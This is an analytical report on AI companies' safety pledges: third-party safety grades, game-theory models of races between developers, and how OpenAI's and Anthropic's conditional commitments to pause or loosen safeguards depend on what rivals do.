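Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the panel's members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Reviewers with such concerns may well grade harshly, but they would probably do so for every company, so the ranking of the companies is more reliable than the grades.

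The standard may also be impossible for any company to meet at present. An A for existential safety requires quantitative safeguards, and the institute found no public plan from any of the nine companies that quantified the risk of losing control. Russell has asked for proof that this risk is below one in a hundred million per year, the level he compares to requirements for nuclear reactors. Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for a system that does not exist yet. A failing grade may therefore reflect the state of the science as much as a company's effort. Russell would presumably answer that being unable to calculate the risk is a reason not to build the system.

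Google DeepMind complained in 2025 that the grades left out some of its safety work, according to City AM's *AI giants ‘fundamentally unprepared’ for dangers of human level intelligence*. The institute largely accepts this limitation, saying it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It does not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish the details. Grades can also be too high, since the institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

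Unpublished work deserves less credit in an assessment of a shared plan than in a general safety assessment, because companies cannot rely on promises they have not seen. OpenAI, for example, cannot rely on Z.ai's internal strategy, however good it may be.

Mistral objected in 2026 that the method penalizes developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is also risky. The objection is fair for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. An open-weight developer has particular reason to say in advance which capabilities it would refuse to release, because it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

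The low grades for Chinese companies need similar care. In 2025 the institute acknowledged that it was scoring self-governance and information sharing, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for the 2026 edition, but an F for DeepSeek still reflects missing documents more than anything reviewers could observe inside the company.

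The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades to create reputational pressure that offsets companies' commercial incentives, according to its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half had taken part. Participation is weak evidence of that effect, and it has not grown recently. Five of eight companies answered in December and five of nine in July.

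### Other assessments

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, reached a similar conclusion in July 2025, when it described the companies' safety practices as "weak to very weak", according to City AM. It has since revised its ratings, most recently in July 2026, so this may no longer be its view. The agreement between SaferAI and the institute in 2025 is also weaker evidence than two independent studies would be, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators to assess safety frameworks and draws on evidence SaferAI collected, although the institute's own reviewers assign the grades.

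METR's list of common elements shows where the companies' plans already overlap, without ranking the companies. It is more useful than a ranking to someone drafting a shared plan. But it may make the companies look closer than they are, because two companies can both promise to halt while setting very different conditions.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report went deeper than either scorecard and found a low risk of catastrophe. That finding and the D+ that Anthropic received in July can both be right, because METR assessed the danger from particular existing models, while the institute's reviewers asked whether Anthropic was ready for much more capable ones. A capability jump would shorten the time between the existing models and the more capable ones.

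### Whether the graders look for a shared plan

The Index measures whether each company has its own plan. No indicator covers whether a company has agreed with its rivals on what they would do after a capability jump. When assessing a company's strategy, the institute also leaves out documents that mainly advise others, such as governments. The closest measure is whether companies have signed common texts, including the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but signing the same text does not commit them to respond together.

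The institute discusses the missing shared plan in its introduction, but the reviewers did not grade it. The institute notes that recent calls from company leaders for a slowdown or pause depend on several well-resourced developers in different countries stopping at once, on terms everyone can verify. These calls also do not define the trigger, the decision-maker or the end condition, which are three of the six parts of a shared plan.

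The panel's advice could even conflict with such an agreement. The panel wants companies to restore promises to pause regardless of what their rivals do, whereas a joint agreement would probably release a company if the others broke it. A company that replaced its unilateral promise with a well-enforced agreement might get a lower grade. The reviewers have enough discretion to avoid that result, and at least one favors coordination. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that he welcomed chief executives' recent gestures toward coordinating a pause, although he thought they were still not telling people how urgent the risk was.

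Improving each company's plan would not necessarily make the plans compatible. Anthropic and OpenAI could both earn an A for precise, measurable thresholds and still set different triggers for AI research.

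## How a race can reduce safety even when every competitor wants it

Competition can push two companies below the level of safety that each would choose alone, even if both have excellent safety plans. Researchers have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Their models leave out most of what happens inside a real company, but they help explain when a company would slow down and what a shared plan would have to change.

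### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

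In a model of an AI race, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. At e = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. No team wants a disaster, and any team that was sure of winning would choose complete safety.

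Suppose two teams, with μ = 1 and e = 1, both start with safety at 0.8, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth 0.8 to it, the chance that its AI works, and a loss is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.008 to its expected payoff. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and the other team does too, for the same reason. The two effects are equal only when both teams' safety has fallen to 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

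At that point the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both had kept complete safety, each would still have had a 50% chance of winning, but its expected payoff would have been 0.5.

For n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety in the model is therefore higher when there are fewer teams, when they mind less about losing, and when μ is large. A large μ increases safety because differences in capability then matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on precautions.

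### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, x, and for teams that know every team's. In the table, k is en − e + 1, and Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams. Safety never exceeds 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
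| Their own capability | x/k | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

To illustrate the last row, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the follower has 0.6, and e = 1. If the leader sets its safety level above 0.3, the follower could overtake it by taking bigger risks. The leader therefore goes no higher than 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

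These are the results for a few cases:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, with μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four others. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), having many competitors has a drawback because splitting up the industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

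A shared plan would need companies to tell each other more, but teams in the 2013 model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Real companies have at least some idea of their own capability, so the more useful question is whether they are safer if they also know their rivals'. The answer depends partly on luck, which the 2013 model leaves out because the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of races between states. How much a small lead improves a competitor's odds depends on how "decisive" the race is: a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 6, and 55% at 2. In the paper's main example, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when decisiveness is above about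 6, and safer below that. When luck matters, a small cut in safety does little to improve a competitor's odds, and a competitor that sees it is far behind may stop trying. Even with luck, competitors that know nothing are at least as safe as those that know only their own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the model, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it is weak evidence that the model is right.

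In both models, competitors choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other, although real companies can. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and found that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. A company whose internal model stays hidden from rivals for months can build a large lead before anyone responds. Proof that rivals are keeping to an agreement is therefore more clearly useful than detailed news of how close they are, which could tempt a company to sprint.

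### Two different games

People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It could instead be an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to slow down if it is confident the other will too. The difference matters because the two games need different solutions.

The first number in each cell below is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. The numbers are only illustrative.

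**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Assurance game**

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B, A gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Reassurance does not help, because a company would still race even if it were certain its rival would slow down. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, can stop both companies from racing.

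In the assurance game, a company that races while its rival slows down gets 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. The game then has two stable outcomes, one where both companies slow down and one where both race. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, it expects 3p from slowing down and 1 + p from racing, so it should slow down if p is above one half.

Coordinating a slowdown gets harder with more companies. If a single holdout would spoil the agreement, and a company thinks each of its four rivals is 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is only 41% (assuming they decide independently). The company would race, even though it thinks each rival will probably slow down.

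In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, a preference that fits the assurance game. Such statements are easy to make, so they do not prove much. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a reason to think that companies' real incentives could come to match this stated preference.

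In their model, a firm keeps developing as long as the proportional gain in its future profits exceeds the risk of a disaster that ends those profits. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise profits by 2%. If the month carries a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 3%, it wants to stop, provided its rival stops too. The same two companies could therefore start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and end in an assurance game as the technology becomes more dangerous.

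This is only partly reassuring, because the firm counts its own lost profits but not other people's losses. It therefore accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for 2% more profit. The public would presumably want it to stop much sooner.

Trust also matters once stopping has become attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because a firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops is tempted to wait and stop second. A plan could reduce that temptation by having all firms stop on the same date.

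### Moving from one game to the other

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, identify five factors that make companies more willing to cooperate. One is trust, which is p in the example above. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the tables: a larger benefit when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that takes advantage of a cautious rival, and a worse result when neither cooperates.

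Small changes to the payoffs can greatly reduce the trust companies need in order to slow down. In the assurance game, raising the payoff for slowing down alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers the trust a company needs from one half to one third. A shared plan could raise that payoff by keeping the first pause short or letting a company resume as soon as it catches a rival cheating. Fines and legal liability instead lower the payoff for racing while a rival slows down, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and makes it so hard to escape.

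Other industries show that self-regulation can work but may need an outside authority. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Experts generally consider the nuclear program more successful. This may be because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose meaningful sanctions.

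Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also find it easier to cooperate, because each can punish a betrayal in the next round. Frontier developers release new models every few months, which is a reason for optimism in ordinary times. A capability jump could remove that advantage, because rivals cannot count on a next round if one company's lead might soon become permanent. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress may make development closer to a one-off game.

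### Companies that fall behind

The 2013 model, in which close races are the most dangerous, suggests that a shared plan should protect the leader's margin, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that this depends on how hostile the competitors are. If hostility is moderate, or the follower is far behind, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the follower is fairly capable, it risks cutting corners on safety while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

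In a laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who lagged were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier moves. Such games differ greatly from a real race. In the version described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but a company whose risks go badly loses only its own winnings. A catastrophe that also harmed the cautious company would change both companies' incentives.

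If followers are the danger, a plan needs to offer them something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the pact, so it is self-enforcing. For AI companies, the obvious thing to share would be safety research, though sharing it has its own complication.

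### How better safety methods can invite more risk

If researchers discovered a cheap way to make AI safer and gave it to every company, the companies' systems might still be just as risky years later. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses a model by Trager and co-authors to explain this effect, which economists call risk compensation. Once a given level of performance becomes safer, companies can increase performance without exceeding the earlier level of risk, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

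More safety work can fail to reduce risk even when a lab has no rival. *Notes on risk compensation* analyzes this single-lab case, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose the value of a lab's AI rises in proportion to its capability, C, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − C/S, where S is the amount of safety work available. The lab does best by choosing C = S/2, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If S doubles from 10 to 20, the lab doubles C from 5 to 10, and the risk is still 50%.

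The result changes if something limits capability. If C cannot go above 10, raising S from 20 to 40 cuts the risk to 25%. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. Hardly anyone would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early improvements probably led to more crashes in total. Later improvements made flying much safer because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

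Risk compensation is a weak argument against safety research. Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is very unlikely to raise the total risk in practice, since that requires restrictive assumptions, though the improvement could still lose much of its benefit. Risk compensation is a better argument for combining shared research with an agreed ceiling on capability, which would play the same role as the limit of 10 in the example.

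### How realistic the assumptions are

The 2013 model has a single winner. That could be right if the first company to reach recursive self-improvement pulled far ahead, but so far several companies have sold competing AI models at the same time. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead.

The problem can arise even without a single winner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 6% a year if they raced, and by 3% if they kept to the pace of safety research. Both firms are then better off keeping to that pace together if racing carries a constant disaster risk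 of more than 3% a year, which is the growth they give up by not racing.

But each firm would earn even more for a while by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find that the firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely but does not guarantee it.

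The value of winning is also uncertain. The 2013 model fixes it at 1, but in practice a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and Askell and colleagues note that such advantages sometimes outweigh those of being first. If losing does a company little harm, e is low and the race is safer. A capability jump could raise the stakes again, since even a short lead might become very valuable. Companies may therefore find it hardest to cooperate around a capability jump, which is also when they most need to.

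Finally, the model treats safety purely as a cost. Drug companies also race to market, but they generally do not abandon safety, because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. AI companies face some of the same pressures. Customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data or invent facts, so part of the safety work pays for itself. But customers are much less able to judge whether a company has taken precautions against a rare catastrophe, and most of the victims would be other people. The assumption therefore fits the risks that a shared plan would cover better than it fits everyday reliability.

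### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Some critics think the word "race" is part of the problem. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, such as an incentive to cut corners. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can lead them to act that way.

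This argument works in an assurance game, where a company that keeps hearing that its rivals will never slow down lowers its estimate of p and races once p falls below the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk makes no difference, because the company would have raced anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favor racing mistake the situation for a prisoner's dilemma because they overestimate the benefits of racing and underestimate the risks, including the risk of provoking the other side to race.

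Most of the criticism concerns the supposed race between the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used this race to argue for government contracts and against regulation. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that officials and companies use national security in the same way. Transformer also reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses.

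Some of these arguments have good replies. Transformer acknowledges that the leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have said they want to build AGI, though their companies spend far less than American ones. Some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say, and a warning can be true even if it is useful to a lobbyist. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including competition among companies for a small pool of researchers.

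The criticism of the China story does not apply to the companies' own rivalry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the race between the two countries as largely a fiction, but the race to AGI between companies based mainly in the United States as real. Those companies would still compete for customers, staff and computing power even if everyone used a different word for the race. What they say could still affect p, but only if their rivals have reason to believe it.

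## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company that fears slowing down alone can make a conditional commitment, a promise that holds only if its rivals meet some condition, such as slowing down too or having similar safeguards. OpenAI made an unusual one in 2018 and has since dropped it, and Anthropic rebuilt much of its policy around conditional commitments in February 2026. These commitments protect a company from being the only one to stop, but they can also leave every company waiting for another to go first.

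### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). It feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it (quoted in index.vn). The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

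In the 2013 race model, the leader cuts corners because a follower might overtake it. OpenAI's promise addressed this directly, since a follower that joins the leader removes that pressure. But OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI. The promise was also better suited to a race with one clear leader. If several companies were close together, each could reasonably believe that the others should be assisting it.

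In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out its promise to step aside. Euronews concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. Omitting the promise is not the same as revoking it, but a rival could hardly plan around it now. By June, OpenAI (2026) said five principles guided its work, beginning with "democratization". Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written in April that the way to stop AGI from making people "do crazy things" was to share it so broadly that nobody controlled it alone. Sharing it that broadly could make losing the race less damaging, but it would not reduce the number of companies racing.

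### OpenAI's right to loosen its safeguards

A year earlier, OpenAI had adopted a clause that works in the opposite direction. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area of capability only after rigorously confirming that a rival has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

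Whether OpenAI could meet the condition on overall risk depends on the danger. Someone who wants help making a weapon can already use the rival's unprotected model, so a second unprotected model may add little risk. With loss of control, however, each company adds its own risk. If two companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 2%. If OpenAI applied the condition strictly, it would therefore struggle to justify using the clause for the dangers that matter most in a capability jump.

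OpenAI's internal advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore make ordinary approval easier to get, and OpenAI would not have to make the public announcement that the clause requires.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in 2025. In its framework, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they do much less good if only one company adopts them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. The most serious category in Meta's 2025 framework covered models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that rivals' models already posed might not count toward the threshold.

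### Anthropic's earlier duty to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The company committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception to its duty to pause, and the exception grew over time. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic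 would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The duty to pause was therefore already conditional in principle, although many people understood it as binding.

### What changed on February 24, 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the company's general duty to pause. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

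Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals do, it would maintain its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, publish a risk report every three to six months, and publicly set itself safety goals. It described the goals as targets for grading its progress, not as hard commitments. Its plans for the AI research threshold, such as logging all critical development work, also don't depend on what rivals do.

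The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. A developer that reaches the AI research threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. A shared plan needs a decision-maker of this kind, but no outside body had this authority over all the frontier developers.

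Anthropic changed what it committed to do in the future, including on security against theft by states, which it had previously presented as its own obligation. Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguards already in place.

The most important change they identify is that Anthropic now starts from weaker future safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals have strong ones or if it has a clear lead. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. With perfect information, the two approaches might often lead to the same decision. But when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, the old approach favors stopping and the new one favors continuing.

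### The promises about competitors

Appendix A of the policy sets out three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
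| Competitors are careful | There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and deployment until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is "strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

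These promises do not cover the situation that worries people most. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each three months away from a highly capable model. One rival has excellent safeguards and the other publishes nothing. Anthropic has no clear lead and lacks strong evidence that both rivals are careful, so it has not promised to delay in this case, however dangerous its own model may be.

Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead can also stop applying. If the company had a four-month lead and spent three of those months on safety, it might no longer consider its lead significant. It could then proceed even if it had no convincing argument that the model was safe.

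Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgment. If it goes ahead with a model partly because others already pose similar risks, and it considers the industry-wide risk high, it must publish its reasoning in a report that also compares its models and safeguards with competitors' and describes what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

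### Revisions up to July

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July without changing the three promises in Appendix A. In version 3.1, the company added that it could pause in other situations and would strongly consider doing so. It called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Every company has that freedom, so it gives rivals little assurance.

Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report, but it also narrowed Anthropic's promise to share the full report internally, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Most other staff receive a version with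 minimal redactions.

The policy also lets Anthropic change these promises with very little warning. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the company can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. A rival that had paused because of one of the promises could learn that same day that the promise no longer applied. A shared plan would need a notice period, or a rule that no company can change its terms alone.

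### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. By early 2026, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the security measures the old policy might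 eventually have required were beyond any single company. RAND, a research organization, considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt great pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. In November, under the new policy, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI research. This fits his argument, but it is only one case, and the company had redefined the threshold by then.

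The argument identifies a real weakness in the old policy but does not show that removing the pause was the best solution. The pressure arose because the company had to judge for itself whether it should stop. Letting an outsider decide would have relieved some of that pressure while keeping the pause.

Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier, which he does not name, would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would too, so he needs the stronger claim that these companies would refuse to pause even if everyone else did. He evidently doubts that they would join an industry-wide pause, but says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if one looked possible.

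### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund were initially quite negative about the new policy but came to view it more favorably. They worry that the policy makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding similar transparency. They point out that a pause would have been a credible warning because pausing is costly. A report that calls the risk unacceptable would get much less attention when the company releases the model anyway.

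Williams and Freund still prefer the change to the two alternatives they consider. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the exception when the time came. The second option would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Williams and Freund also thought an actual pause was unlikely under the old policy, so they see the change as a smaller loss than other critics do. But they argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

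The most serious objection is that Anthropic's employees had described the old policy as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz gives examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on such assurances and that Anthropic benefited from them.

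In Anthropic's defense, its policy always allowed revisions, and Hubinger says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how favorable the political environment would be. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. The right to revise the policy answers the charge that Anthropic broke its formal terms, but it is a weaker answer to someone who asked whether the company would really stop and was told it would.

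The two sides agree more than they appear to. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still face consequences for breaking its word. Thezvi gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to choose whether to pause, but concludes that the company now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". That is overstated, since Anthropic still promises to publish risk reports on a schedule, and anyone can see if it fails to. The description is fairer for the promises to delay, which depend on evidence that outsiders may never see.

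The drawback for a shared plan is that the change gives rivals a reason to trust Anthropic's future promises less, even if they think the change was sensible.

### Two firms that wait for each other

Suppose firms A and B are both training more powerful models, and each publishes the same promise: "We will pause when we have strong evidence that the other has paused." Both are sincere and would prefer a joint pause to a race. But each sees that the other is still training, so both continue. This could go on indefinitely without either firm breaking its promise.

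If both firms had stopped on Monday, the same promises would have kept them stopped, as long as each could see that the other had stopped. The promises can therefore sustain either outcome, but they give the firms no way to get from both continuing to the better outcome of both stopping.

The firms could reverse the default, with each promising to pause on March 1 unless it has strong evidence that the other will continue. Two honest firms would then both stop, even if neither could inspect the other's work. But a dishonest firm could keep training in secret and gain the lead.

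OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before it can loosen its safeguards, while Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals before its promises to delay apply. If neither could see what the other was doing, then under their own rules OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards in place, but Anthropic would not have to delay.

Verification can help by changing what each firm believes. Suppose B announces that it has paused, but A thinks there is only a 40% chance that it has. With the payoffs in the assurance game above, A should pause only if it puts that chance above 50%, so it continues.

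Now suppose an inspector visits B. The inspector confirms a real stop 95% of the time and misses secret training 10% of the time. In 100 such cases, B would have stopped in 40, and the inspector would confirm 38 of them. B would be secretly training in the other 60, and the inspector would wrongly clear six. A favorable report is therefore correct in 38 of 44 cases, or 86%, so A should pause if it receives one.

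The table shows how A's confidence depends on the inspector. The last column applies if A has promised to pause only on "strong evidence", which A takes to mean 90% confidence.

| Chance that the inspector misses secret training | A's confidence after a favorable report | Is pausing in A's interest? | Does A's promise require it to pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 86% | Yes | No |
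| 30% | 68% | Yes | No |
| 70% | 48% | No | No |

A fairly unreliable inspector could therefore make pausing worthwhile without providing the strong evidence needed to trigger some promises. Firms that attach very strict conditions to their promises may end up less bound to pause than their own interests would justify.

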